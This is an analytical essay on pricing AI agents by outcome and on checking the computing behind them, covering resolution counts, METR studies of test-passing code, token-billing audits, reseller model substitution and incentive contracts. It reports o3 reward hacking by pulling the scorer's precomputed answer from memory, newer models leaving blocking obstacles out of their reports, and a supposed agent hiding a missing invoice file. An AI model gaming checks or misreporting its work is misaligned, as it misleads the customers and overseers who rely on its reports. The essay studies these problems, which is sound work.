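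My AskAI reports that Sierra, another seller of customer-service agents, charges for outcomes that the user explicitly agrees to during the conversation. This should keep many of the people who gave up out of the count, but it also gives Sierra a reason to have its agent press users to agree.

Salesforce defends its definition mainly by arguing that everybody can apply it in the same way. Raje called it a "deterministic" set of rules, meant to minimise disputes, and said customers can estimate their bills from the number of sessions and the expected resolution rate. If a customer disputes a charge, Salesforce can supply transcripts to show that it applied the rules correctly. The transcripts would settle whether the user gave negative feedback, but would not help a customer whose complaint is that the user left without giving any.

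Intercom puts some responsibility on customers, who can configure Fin to hand over when it detects frustration. They can also list and read every conversation they paid for. Zendesk says in its marketing material that a bot that doesn't truly resolve requests is "scaling false success", which its new verification step is meant to prevent.

There is a trade-off between a rule that both sides can apply mechanically and one that follows what the user wanted. Salesforce's two-hour rule is easier to check, because a customer can verify that two hours passed. Zendesk's rule is probably closer to what the user wanted, but the customer has to take some of the language model's judgment on trust.

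Even a simple rule can cause confusion. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's own forum, bosbeest asked why anybody would write to a user in the same chat if not to solve the problem. Intercom's staff replied that the company had wrongly told customers at an event that a colleague's reply after Fin's answer would cancel the charge. The charge depends on whether the user asks for further help. So when an employee corrects a bad answer before the user asks for it, the customer pays for both the employee and Fin.

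### Sales leads and other verdicts

Companies also use these agents to decide whether a possible buyer is worth a salesperson's time. The agent's output is a judgment, and the company may not know for months whether it was right. HubSpot charges $1 for each lead its prospecting agent recommends. The Pricing Conundrum objects that the price doesn't depend on whether the person becomes a customer.

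Intercom charges $9.99 when its agent Fin finds that a prospect meets the customer's criteria and $0.99 when it doesn't, so it earns ten times as much if Fin decides that a borderline prospect qualifies. Letting the customer write the criteria reduces this problem, but some cases are still borderline. HubSpot's customer-service agent also qualifies leads, but HubSpot charges the same whether the agent marks a lead as qualified, partially qualified or not qualified. This flat price doesn't favour any one answer, though it doesn't reward accuracy either.

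Charging more for a qualified lead makes commercial sense, because that is the result the customer wants. But the vendor, which is paid more for qualified leads, also decides which leads qualify. If the sales team later found that half the "qualified" leads were useless, each good one would really have cost about $20.

### Code that passes and code that people accept

In programming, automated tests can check whether new code behaves as specified, but they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought to specify. The people who maintain a program also care whether the code is readable, documented and easy to change.

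In an August 2025 study, METR had Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the projects' own tests on 38% of the tasks, but METR judged that none of it was ready to merge as it stood. Common faults were missing tests, poor documentation and untidy code. METR estimated that fixing a passing attempt would take 20 to 30 minutes, about a third of the time an experienced developer would have needed for the whole task. On that estimate the agent still saved time, but a customer paying per passed test would have paid for unfinished work.

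That model is now old and the sample was small. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) is a stronger test. SWE-bench is a widely used set of real faults in software projects, with automatic tests to decide whether a repair succeeds. METR asked maintainers of three of the projects to review repairs by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the repairs that had passed the tests. This figure allows for the maintainers' own inconsistency, which METR measured by having them review human-written repairs that the projects had already accepted.

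Unlike human developers, the agents had no chance to respond to the reviews, so the study doesn't show that they couldn't produce acceptable code. But on its results, a customer who agreed to pay $10 for every repair that passed the tests would pay $20 for each one they could use, and would also spend time reviewing the rest. Newer models may have narrowed the gap between passing tests and producing usable repairs, but test results alone can't show whether they have.

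Cognition's guarantee avoids much of this by counting only work that the customer has merged.

Agents can also pass a test without doing the task. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reported that OpenAI's o3 exploited the scoring system in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of AI research tasks. In one case, o3 was asked to make a program faster. Its code instead searched the computer's memory for the correct answer, which the scorer had already calculated, and returned that. METR found such behaviour in fewer than 1% of attempts at a broader set of tasks. It thought the main reason for the difference was that o3 could see the scoring code in the first set.

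A provider will want to see the test that decides its pay under the contract, and fairness seems to require showing it. But the test is easier to exploit if the agent can read it while working, or if the provider uses it for training.

Office work often has no test, so the customer decides whether the job is finished by reading the agent's account of what it did. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reported that in two of its tests, the new models failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions.

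Suppose a company asks an agent to reconcile a year of invoices and the file for March is missing. If the agent reports the gap, the company has eleven months of useful work and one clerk can finish the job. If the agent hides the gap, the company has accounts that look complete but aren't. Under a contract that pays for completed reconciliations, the honest report may not count, so the agent can earn more by hiding the gap until somebody finds the error.

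### Who caused the result?

Even when a result is real, the agent may not have caused it. My AskAI describes the spectacles retailer Edel Optics, whose agent resolved 25% to 30% of requests until the retailer's own engineers connected it to the company's user data. The rate then rose by about 50 percentage points overnight, which meant some 2,000 more resolutions on around 4,000 requests a month. At Zendesk's price of $1.50 per resolution, the engineers' improvement would have added about $3,000 to the retailer's monthly bill.

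My AskAI tells this story to support charging for every request, whether or not the agent resolves it, which is how it sells its own product. The argument is also incomplete, because the data connection would have resolved nothing without an agent. The agent resolved much less without the connection, so neither company has an obvious claim to all 2,000 extra resolutions. Under My AskAI's own pricing, the customer keeps the gain but also pays for requests the agent fails to resolve.

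The same problem would affect an output floor. Suppose a provider promises to match last year's resolution rate with a fifth less computing. If the customer then rewrites its help articles and more requests become easy, the provider could make its agent worse and still meet the floor. If the customer instead lets its articles go out of date, the provider could miss the floor even though its agent is as good as ever. Durr warns that buyers who put an agent on top of "a broken process" will be disappointed, and a provider would reasonably say that it had not promised to repair the process.

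Some recorded results would also have happened without the agent. A user who clicks on an article in an automatic reply might have found it with a search a minute later. The customer's gain is the difference the agent made, but a dashboard can show only what happened.

### Where the count follows the value

Durr thinks outcome-based pricing works best for simple, frequent requests, because both sides can agree that a request was resolved. The tasks below run roughly from those where a count is a good guide to those where it is a poor one.

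| Task | What a provider might count | How the count can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Resetting a password | Successful logins afterwards | The user might have managed alone |
| Reporting an order's status | Correct answers, checked against the order system | The user needed the order changed |
| Repairing a software fault | Repairs that the customer merged | New faults appear later |
| Settling a complaint | Conversations that ended without a request for a person | The user gave up |
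| Qualifying a sales lead | Leads that met the criteria | The lead never buys |
| Analysing a market or a contract | Reports delivered | The report omits what the agent could not find |

In the first two rows, the customer's own systems hold evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's transcript. Complaints are harder to check because only the user has the evidence, and the users with the most useful information are the least likely to answer a survey. For the last two rows, the evidence may arrive after the customer has paid the provider.

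In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, an employer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the others in another, with stronger incentives in the first. A customer could do the same by paying per result for password resets and on some other basis for complaints. But it would then have to decide who sorts the incoming requests, because a provider that sorted them could put easy complaints in with the work paid per result.

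## Can the customer see how much computing the work took?

A customer that can't fully trust a count of results might want to check the work behind them instead. A contract that specifies the 80 in the bargain also needs somebody to measure it. But the customer usually receives only the agent's answers, an invoice and perhaps a token count, and the provider produces all of them.

The provider knows which model it ran, how it routed requests between models, and what the model wrote before it answered. Many models reason at length before answering, and most major providers withhold this reasoning but charge for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes OpenAI's documentation, which states that reasoning tokens "are billed as output tokens" although customers can't see them. Sun, Wang and colleagues found in *CoIn* (2025) that reasoning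 tokens often outnumber answer tokens by more than ten to one, so most of a token bill can be for text the customer never reads.

### Bills for tokens the model never produced

Even visible text has no single correct token count. A model might produce the word "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the same letters also split into "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus". A provider could report four tokens instead of two, and the customer would see the same word. This example comes from Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*

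Artola Velasco and colleagues found that a provider could overcharge even if it had to publish the probabilities its model gave to each possible next token. An odd split of the text into tokens would look suspicious, but the provider could use only plausible splits. With one small Llama model, the extra charge reached 11.2% when the model chose each token from the most likely ones that together made up 99% of the probability, and 0.28% when they made up 90%.

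Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, give the probabilities to an independent auditor instead. The auditor estimates how many tokens the model would normally use for each text, compares this with the number the provider reported, and adds up the evidence over many answers. In experiments with openly available models, the method detected overcounting within about 70 answers, with less than a 5% chance of accusing an honest provider. Charging by the character would be simpler, because the customer can count characters and their number stays the same however the text is split into tokens, but the customer can't count the characters in reasoning it never receives.

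Sun and colleagues propose that the provider commit to a record of the hidden reasoning tokens before any audit. The provider turns each token and the text around it into a numerical fingerprint, then combines the fingerprints into one code that would no longer match if anyone altered them. The auditor checks a sample of the fingerprints against the code and uses a small trained model to judge whether the reasoning relates to the answer.

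This caught up to 94.7% of inflated records when the provider had added three fake tokens for every real one, but only 40.1% when a tenth of the tokens were fake. A provider that cut its reasoning by a fifth and billed for the old amount would add one fake token for every four real ones, which is much closer to the second case. Genuine reasoning can also look irrelevant, since models try ideas that lead nowhere. When a language model reread genuine passages that the small model had wrongly rejected, it also rejected 36.7% of them.

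*Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) showed that a dishonest provider could defeat this audit and two others, including the one based on probabilities, because all three relied on evidence from the provider.

AI agents add a bookkeeping problem, because one task can set off many model calls through several companies. A bill might count one call twice and leave out another. In *Where Did My Tokens Go?*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) propose that providers sign a receipt for each call, so that the customer can match receipts to charges. Their test system ran at 94.4% to 107.4% of its normal throughput with signed receipts, so speed is not much of an obstacle. A signature shows which number the provider reported, but the provider would need to add proof that the number is right, for instance from the trusted hardware described below.

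### Tokens the task did not need

A provider that counts every token correctly can still earn more by making the model do needless work. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) shows that this holds even when the extra computing barely improves the answer. A common way to improve accuracy is to have a model attempt a question several times and take the majority answer. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes how a provider could run more attempts than the vote needed, claim that all of them were necessary, and pass even an exact statistical audit.

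Padding can also appear in the answer itself. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers from four openly available models could be made more than ten times as long, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points on average. A customer that checked only whether the answers were right would barely notice the change.

Their test relies on the diminishing returns of padding. The auditor sends each question twice, once as it is and once with an added prompt that should lengthen the answer. If the provider has already padded its answers, the added prompt makes less difference. With 20 questions, the test detected padding 85.1% of the time on average across services that padded different shares of their answers, and its false alarm rate stayed below 2%.

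A different test checks for too little reasoning. Businesses that call a model directly can often choose how much effort it makes, from low to maximum, and higher effort usually means a larger bill. Many of them buy access through a reseller, which can change the setting before passing the request on. Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?*, send the same puzzle twice in random order, at the effort level the customer pays for and at a lower one. If the reseller treats both requests alike, either answer is equally likely to be better. The evidence that it treats them differently is

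E = ∫₀¹ (1 + f)^s (1 − f)^(d−s) df

where d is the number of pairs in which one answer was better, s is the number of those that the paid request won, and f is the share of its winnings that an imaginary gambler bets on the paid request each time. The auditor certifies the service once E reaches 20, which keeps the chance of certifying a cheat to 5%. Six wins out of six give an E of about 18, and seven out of seven give about 32.

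On a test service that the researchers controlled, all of the honest versions and 3.7% of the downgraded ones passed. But seven of the 27 models couldn't be tested this way. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, for example, did about as well on the puzzles at low effort as at high effort. An audit of Claude Fable 5.2 would cost over $10, which the researchers considered too much for ordinary users, though a company spending $5,000 a month could easily afford it.

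The larger limitation for the bargain is that the test can rule out only that the provider treats every effort level the same. A provider that cut reasoning by a fifth at every level could still pass, because answers from the more expensive levels would be better than those from the cheaper ones. A customer that buys a finished support agent usually can't run the test, because it has no effort setting to vary.

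### A cheaper model under the same name

A provider can substitute a smaller model for the one it promised, or a compressed copy that stores the model's numbers less precisely. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tests several ways to detect this, mostly on compressed copies.

| Test | What the auditor needs | What Cai and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Training a classifier on the answers | Text from both versions | 49% to 52% accuracy, where guessing gives 50% |
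| Asking the model what it is | Nothing | At best the model's family and developer |
| Running a standard exam | Scores for the genuine model | 78.2% for a large Llama model, 77.8% for its compressed copy |
| Comparing the spread of answers | Answers from the genuine model | No better than chance when a fifth of answers came from the copy |
| Comparing token probabilities | Probabilities from the provider and a genuine copy of the model | Sensitive to compression, with some noise from hardware and software |

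Text is weak evidence of which model wrote it, because one model can answer the same question in many ways. Compressing a model changes the probability of each wording only slightly, so an auditor would need a great many answers to detect it. Classifiers are much better at telling unrelated models apart, with about 98% accuracy in earlier work that Cai and colleagues cite. A customer therefore has a reasonable chance of noticing a completely different model, but little chance of noticing a subtler cost saving such as compression.

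Token probabilities give the auditor more evidence than the text alone. If the genuine model chose "refund" with a probability of 71% and a copy would have chosen it with 66%, the text is identical but the probabilities differ. However, the auditor has to run the genuine model to get probabilities for comparison, which is impossible if the developer keeps the model private. Providers can also decline to supply probabilities, and Anthropic's interface offered none in March 2025.

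Trusted hardware would avoid the need for a comparison. Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, which can produce a signed statement of the software and model loaded into it. The customer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. The customer also needs a published fingerprint of the genuine model to check the statement against.

Cai and colleagues ran a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip with and without this protection. Throughput fell by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one. If a provider cut its tokens by a fifth and then added the protection, its saving in computing would shrink from 20% to about 17.6% with 64 requests and to 5.5% with one, so a busy provider would keep most of the saving. The customer could use the signed statement to check which model ran and, with suitable software, how many tokens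 it produced, but not whether the task needed them.

### What auditors have found in real services

Most of these experiments show what a dishonest provider could do. The field evidence in this literature is mainly about companies that resell access to other companies' models. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 academic papers, and tested three in depth. Of 24 model services, 11 failed a test of the model's identity. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through the resellers.

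That is a large loss of quality, but 15 of the 17 resellers were anonymous individuals, and a named company with contracts to renew has more to lose. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) also reports downgraded models and pricing deviations among ten commercial gateways, which pass requests on to several models.

Zhang, Zhang and Liu tested seven commercial resellers, and six failed at least one audit. The resellers passed 69 of the 89 audits. In nine, the reseller seemed to deliver less reasoning than the customer had paid for, and in 11 it seemed to use more than the customer had requested. A reseller on a flat subscription saves money by cutting reasoning, while one that adds a margin to each token earns more by increasing it. At one reseller that used more reasoning than requested, a low-effort request cost about five times as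 much as at a reseller that followed the instruction.

Chen and colleagues' padding test flagged seven of 15 services, but six of the seven scored exactly at the threshold. The researchers had set that threshold using openly available models, while these services sold OpenAI's. None of the four services offering the older GPT-4o mini showed any sign of padding, so newer models may react differently to the test. But four of the five services selling GPT-5.4 mini failed and one passed, and the choice of model alone can't explain that difference.

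Some of these results could have innocent explanations. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider may reroute requests when a model is overloaded, and that the same model can give different answers when run on different software. Some gateways state in their documentation that they treat the two highest effort settings as "high". The official models also change. Over four test dates with identical settings, the gap in accuracy between high and low effort on Gemini 3 Flash ranged from 7 to 26 percentage points, so an honest reseller could fail an audit on some days. But one reseller passed all 20 of its audits, so such changes probably don't explain every failure at other resellers. None of these studies shows that a company intended to cheat.

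The provider of an AI agent may buy model access from another company. It could promise a particular model in good faith when a reseller had deceived it about which model it was supplying.

### Does the customer need to know?

If output really stays the same, a provider that uses less computing has become more efficient, and a customer on a fixed fee has lost nothing. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) assume that the customer can't see the model or the token count, and design a contract that pays only for quality.

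This depends on measuring quality well. Suppose the provider in the earlier $5,000 contract, with 10,000 requests a month and a 95% completion rate, cuts computing by a fifth and saves $600. The completion rate stays at 95%, so the provider still meets the output floor, but the share of completed tasks with a serious mistake rises from 2% to 5%. That is 285 more mistakes a month. If each costs $10 to fix, the customer would lose $2,850, more than four times what the provider saves.

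The customer would have to check about 590 completed tasks from before the cut and 590 from after it to have a four-in-five chance of noticing the change at the usual 5% significance threshold. At ten minutes each, that is nearly 200 hours of work. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) reduces this work by starting with a simple check and adding a closer one only when the first result warrants it. Knowing when the provider changed its model or cut its reasoning would also help the customer decide when to check. Some customers, such as hospitals, also need to know which model ran, because testing one model on medical questions reveals little about its replacement.

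The human trials did not verify the cut in hours much better. In the largest study, employees reported their own hours, and some people in the trials quietly worked on their day off. But their salaries did not depend on the hours they reported, whereas a provider paid by the token earns more by reporting a higher count. An employee who secretly works on her day off loses her own free time, and her employer still gets the output. If a provider overstates its token count, the customer pays for the excess. A customer that pays by the token therefore needs independent evidence of the count, while one that pays a fixed fee would do better to spend its money on checking the output.

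## Can payment terms keep quality up when effort is hidden?

A customer that can't see how much computing a provider uses may still be able to make full effort more profitable for the provider than cutting back. Contract theory's standard answer to hidden effort, a form of moral hazard, is to pay for good results. Several papers since 2024 have calculated how much the customer must pay when the provider can secretly choose which model to use.

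*Teaming Up with AI* describes a drop in Claude Code's performance on complex engineering tasks. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, attributed the drop to two changes: the model began setting its own thinking time, and the default effort level was now medium. The changes were meant to save tokens and waiting time, but they also gave customers on a flat subscription less computing for the same fee.

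### The smallest payment that works

Suppose a provider can attempt each task with a costly model or a cheap one. The costly model costs the provider cH per task and succeeds with probability p, while the cheap one costs cL and succeeds with probability q. The customer sees only whether the task succeeded, and pays w for each success. The provider expects to earn wp − cH per task with the costly model and wq − cL with the cheap one, so it will choose the costly model only if

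w(p − q) ≥ cH − cL

The additional successes must bring in at least as much as the additional computing costs.

*Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) applies this to two Anthropic models from 2025. On a set of software repairs, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded 61% of the time at $27.03 per task, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded 50% of the time at $8.05. Opus costs $18.98 more per task and succeeds 11 percentage points more often, so the payment must be at least $18.98/0.11, or about $172.50 per success. Opus costs $44.31 per success ($27.03/0.61), so the customer has to pay nearly four times the cost of the work.

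These costs are averages per attempt, including failed ones. They come from Princeton HAL's *SWE-bench Verified Mini*, a leaderboard for coding agents, which lists $1,351.35 for Opus and $402.69 for Sonnet on the same 50 tasks. The leaderboard uses list prices and ignores discounts for cached text. If caching cut both costs by 80%, the payment would fall to about $34.50, still nearly four times the cost.

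At $172.50 per success, the provider makes about $78 profit per task with either model. The customer has to allow this profit because the provider could use Sonnet, which would succeed half the time, and still collect the payment for each success. Opus adds more value than cost if a success is worth more than $172.50 to the customer. But a customer that could openly buy Sonnet's work at cost would prefer this contract only if a success was worth at least about $884, so some customers will do without Opus even though it would be worth using.

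The condition also applies to the earlier $5,000 contract at $0.50 per completed task. Cutting computing by a fifth saves the provider six cents per task, so the cut is profitable unless the completion rate falls by more than 12 percentage points (0.06/0.50). The provider would profit from the cut even if completions fell from 95% to 84%. The customer would have to pay $6 per completed task to deter a cut that lowered the rate by one point.

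How much the customer must pay depends heavily on which models the provider can choose from. The table adds newer models from Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), which tested agents on 500 software repairs.

| Costly model | Cheap model | Gap in success rate | Gap in cost per task | Payment needed per success | Costly model's cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 11 points | $18.98 | $172.55 | $44.31 |
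| Claude Sonnet 4.5 High | Claude 3.7 Sonnet High | 18 points | $1.50 | $8.33 | $12.89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Luna | 4 points | $1.25 | $31.25 | $1.33 |
| Claude Opus 5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.6 points | $1.19 | $198.33 | $1.33 |

With Sonnet 4.5 High, any price that covers the provider's costs is high enough. It was cheaper and more accurate than Opus 4.1, so a provider with access to it would have had no reason to use Opus 4.1. With Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the payment would have to be about 150 times the cost, because the two models differed by only three repairs out of 500. On tasks like these, the customer would lose very little if the provider used the cheaper model. The contract would be worth its price only if Opus 5 were better in some way that the tests didn't measure, and then the tests would be the wrong basis for payment.

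Small samples also make the required payment uncertain. Opus 4.1's 61% is the average of two runs, which scored 54% and 68%. With costs unchanged, the required payment would be about $475 at 54% and $105 at 68%.

### Judging many tasks together

Saig, Einav and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts*, extend this condition to several models and graded answers. The customer in their model knows how often each model earns each quality score. It doesn't know the provider's costs, but it knows an upper limit, b, on the difference between the best model's cost and the cheapest one's. Payments can't be negative. They prove that the contract with the smallest maximum payment is a statistical test of whether the work came from the best model. If the work passes, the customer pays

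b / (1 − false passes − false failures)

where a false pass is the chance that a cheaper model passes, taking the hardest one to tell apart, and a false failure is the chance that the best model does not. For a single repair by Opus or Sonnet, the denominator is 1 − 0.50 − 0.39 = 0.11, which gives $172.50 again.

They calculated such contracts for three sizes of Llama 2 and CodeLlama, using two sets of programming problems and 80 conversations that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. Not knowing the exact costs raised the payment by about 15% on both programming sets. The easier set needed higher payments than the harder one because the models' success rates on it were closer together. For the conversations, the contract with the smallest maximum payment paid nothing for the lowest scores, a base amount for the middle scores and more for the highest. They acknowledge that these benchmarks are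 far less varied than a real customer's requests.

The customer can save a lot by judging many tasks together. If the customer is certain to stay for 25 repairs, the formula gives a single payment of about $1,130, due only when at least 14 repairs succeed. A provider using Opus meets that target 77% of the time, so the customer pays about $35 per task on average, compared with $105 when it pays for each success separately.

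With 10,000 tasks a month, random variation matters much less. Suppose the customer in the $5,000 contract wants to deter a cut in effort that saves the provider $600 and lowers completions from 95% to 94%. The customer could hold back about $620 of the monthly fee unless at least 9,452 tasks succeeded. A provider that made no cut would miss this target in about 1% of months.

But this test is designed to deter one particular cut. If a smaller cut saved $400 a month and lowered the completion rate by half a percentage point, the provider would still pass nearly half the time. It would lose about $320 a month on average, less than the cut saved. The customer could deter both cuts by raising the target to 9,475 and the amount at stake to about $690, but an honest provider would then miss the target roughly one month in eight.

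### What happens when the customer can leave

Judging many tasks together works if the customer stays long enough, but many AI services let customers leave at any time. Velasevic and colleagues show that paying for each success and paying for a run of successes can both fail when customers are free to leave.

Suppose the customer pays for each success but leaves after the first one, as someone who needs one proof of a theorem might. The provider receives w once, whichever model it uses. Its expected cost until that success is cH/p = $44.31 with Opus and cL/q = $16.10 with Sonnet, so it chooses Sonnet. Raising w doesn't change this choice, because it raises the provider's income equally with either model.

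A price per resolution has the same weakness within a conversation. If a user keeps asking until an answer works, the provider collects one fee no matter how many answers it took.

This isn't always bad for the customer. The job takes an average of 1.64 attempts with Opus and two with Sonnet, so using Sonnet means 0.36 more failed attempts but saves $28 in computing. Sonnet is the better choice for the two parties together unless each failed attempt costs the customer more than about $78, for instance in time spent checking it.

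The other contract pays only if every task succeeds. For a fixed number of pass-or-fail tasks, this is the cheapest way on average to make the provider prefer the better model. But if the customer leaves after the first failure, the record always contains a failure, so the provider is never paid. Its expected loss is $69 with Opus and $16 with Sonnet.

Limiting the contract's length doesn't solve the problem. Velasevic and colleagues give an example with at most two tasks, in which the costly model succeeds three times in four at a cost of, say, $1 per task, and the cheap one succeeds one time in four for free. The contract pays $2 if the customer leaves after one task and it succeeded, or $4 if the customer stays for two and both succeeded. The provider would choose the costly model if it knew the customer would do exactly one task or exactly two. But if the customer leaves when the first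 task succeeds and otherwise tries a second, the provider expects a profit of $0.25 with the costly model and $0.50 with the cheap one.

### A payment that survives an early exit

Velasevic and colleagues propose a running score, M, that compares how well each model would explain the results so far. It starts at 1. With Opus and Sonnet, each success multiplies it by q/p = 0.82 and each failure by (1 − q)/(1 − p) = 1.28. When the customer leaves, it pays

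B if M ≤ 1, and nothing if M > 1

With these two models, M is at most 1 if at least 55.5% of the tasks have succeeded. To find B, the customer considers every rule it might follow for leaving and takes the largest value of

(extra cost of using the costly model until the customer leaves) / (distance between the two models' results at that point)

The distance is the largest difference between the models' chances of producing any set of results, such as those that pass the test. Velasevic and colleagues prove that no contract with a smaller maximum payment makes the provider prefer the costly model under every exit rule.

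With Opus and Sonnet and at most three tasks, B is about $394. If both sides knew the customer would stay for all three, $351 would be enough, so the freedom to leave adds 12%. B is this high because the customer could leave after two tasks if one succeeded and one failed, and otherwise stay for the third. Velasevic and colleagues calculated the markup for limits of 25 to 200 tasks and found that it grew with the limit.

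They also designed a contract to make a provider choose Claude Sonnet 4.5 High over Claude 3.7 Sonnet High, and it deterred every other Claude model on the leaderboard too. But in a made-up example, they found that a contract designed against one cheap model could fail to deter another that was both less accurate and more expensive.

Under this contract, B is the same whether the customer stays for one task or three, so a customer that leaves after one successful repair pays $394 for it. A customer can also try to avoid paying by leaving as soon as M rises above 1. With a limit of three tasks, a customer that did this would pay an honest provider nothing 63% of the time.

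Velasevic and colleagues propose protecting honest providers by paying at somewhat higher values of M, in return for a larger B. But one failure raises M to 1.28, and if the customer still paid at that score, a provider who left after a single task would be paid whether or not it had succeeded, and would have no reason to use Opus. The cutoff therefore has to stay below 1.28, and at that level the general guarantee is only that honest providers go unpaid no more than about 78% of the time.

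The customer could instead agree to leave only at the end of a month. The theory allows a month's work to count as one step, and a month with thousands of tasks gives a much clearer result than a single repair.

The provider may also change models partway through, but the theorem compares only using the costly policy throughout with using one particular alternative throughout. For example, after two successes M is 0.67, and a failure on the third task would raise it only to 0.86, so a provider that knew the customer would leave after that task could use Sonnet for it and still be sure of its $394.

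To calculate M, the customer needs to know both models' success rates. If it knows only the rate the provider has promised, s₀, it can use a score that works like a series of bets. The score starts at 1, and after each task the customer multiplies it by

1 + λ(s₀ − s)

where s is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and λ is the size of the bet, which the customer chooses before seeing the result. Failures raise the score and successes lower it. If the provider keeps its promise, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. With the right λ, this score is identical to M, and nearby values of λ cost only a little more. But the customer still needs both models' success rates and costs to work out how large B should be.

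### When a proper check costs money

These contracts assume that the customer can judge each result for free. The adaptive contracts mentioned earlier (Saig and colleagues, 2026) account for the cost of a closer check that may follow a rough first signal. They assume that the provider has several models and that the customer knows how likely each model is to produce each result.

If the rough signal and the closer check are independent, the customer can efficiently calculate the cheapest contract for the best model and needs to pay for only one combination of results. If they aren't independent and there are many possible models, even an approximately optimal contract can be too hard to compute.

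A test of the idea used 805 prompts with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The rough signal of quality was whether an answer was longer than 250 characters. The closer check cost $0.30 and had a judge compare the answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for each long answer without the closer check, but checked every short answer and paid $0.47 for each one the judge preferred. Assuming that a preferred answer was worth $2, the customer gained 14% more than under the best contract without the option of a closer check.

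By their figures, GPT-4o gave short answers 11% of the time, so the customer spent about three cents per answer on checks and five on payments. Running GPT-4o cost less than half a cent per answer.

In a second test, on 500 software repairs with six OpenAI models, the customer's best plan depended on the price of further tests. When they were cheap, the customer ran them after the initial tests had all passed. At a higher price, the customer ran them only after the initial tests had all failed, and at an even higher price, didn't run them at all.

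In theory, a customer that checks at random can halve how often it checks and double what it pays when a check finds a good result, without changing the provider's incentives. Repeating this would cut the cost of checking to almost nothing, but it would leave the provider with a minute chance of an enormous payment, and no real provider would accept those terms.

Saig and colleagues get a sensible answer again by assuming either that the customer can't commit in advance to how often it will check, or that a checked answer can never earn more than an unchecked one. In one example, random checking then reduced the customer's total cost from 6.6 to about 6.3 or 6.4, a saving of 3% to 4%.

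### Choosing the model and the amount of thinking

A provider can save money by using a smaller model or by cutting the same model's reasoning time. Sreenivas and Larson consider both choices. They assume that quality rises with the number of tokens but levels off, and that the provider receives a fixed share of the value of the work. They also assume that both sides know the models' costs and that the customer can measure quality exactly.

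The provider then adds tokens until its share of the improvement no longer covers their cost. It stops too early unless it receives the full value. If its share is high enough, it also switches from the cheap model to the better one. A flat fee on top changes neither decision, because the provider keeps the fee regardless of what it chooses.

Sreenivas and Larson fitted their model to small open models on 2,962 mathematics questions and 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When choosing between two sizes of Llama 3.2 for the mathematics questions, the provider should switch to the larger one once the customer offers a share of about 37%, which is also the best offer for the customer. A simulated provider that learned by trial and error switched at 41%.

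The fitted curve also shows how much quality is lost under this contract. With a 37% share of the value of its work, the provider would use about 590 tokens per question and get 70% of questions right. With the full value, it would use about 800 tokens and get 78% right. So even when paid for quality, the provider would use 26% fewer tokens than is best for both sides together. This is close to the one-fifth cut in hours in the 100-80-100 bargain, but here output falls too.

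In theory, the provider could pay the customer an upfront fee for the job and keep the full value of the work. It would then choose the right model and number of tokens. But few software companies would pay a customer for the right to answer its support email.

### A result the provider can't influence

All these contracts depend on the recorded result being a fair measure of the work. In the condition w(p − q) ≥ cH − cL, p and q are the rates at which Opus's and Sonnet's results are recorded as successes, which may differ from how often those results are useful. Suppose the provider tunes its agent so that Sonnet's recorded success rate rises from 50% to 60% without any real improvement. The required payment then rises from $172.50 to about $1,900 per success. If Sonnet's recorded rate reaches 61%, no payment per success will make the provider choose Opus, and raising the payment makes the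 tuning more profitable.

The contract in the experiment with short and long answers would be easy to exploit in this way. In the theoretical model, the provider chooses only which AI model to run, but a provider could also tell an AI model to keep its answers short. Under that contract, using GPT-4o honestly earns the provider about 4.6 cents per answer after computing costs. The provider would earn more if it limited GPT-4o mini to 250 characters per answer and at least about 10% of those answers won the comparison. GPT-4o mini's naturally short answers won 39% of the time. The customer would also have to pay $0.30 to check each answer.

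Hidden tests and independent records are harder for the provider to influence, but the customer may cheat when results depend on its judgment. A customer that pays only for work it accepts can save money by rejecting good work, and one close to the cutoff in the running test has a strong reason to record one more failure.

The success rates that the contracts rely on also go out of date. On Vals AI's test in September 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna completed 93% of repairs for four cents each. With a model like that, a provider could easily meet a 55.5% target set for Opus 4.1 and Sonnet in 2025. The customer would get better work than the contract required, but at a price based on much higher costs.

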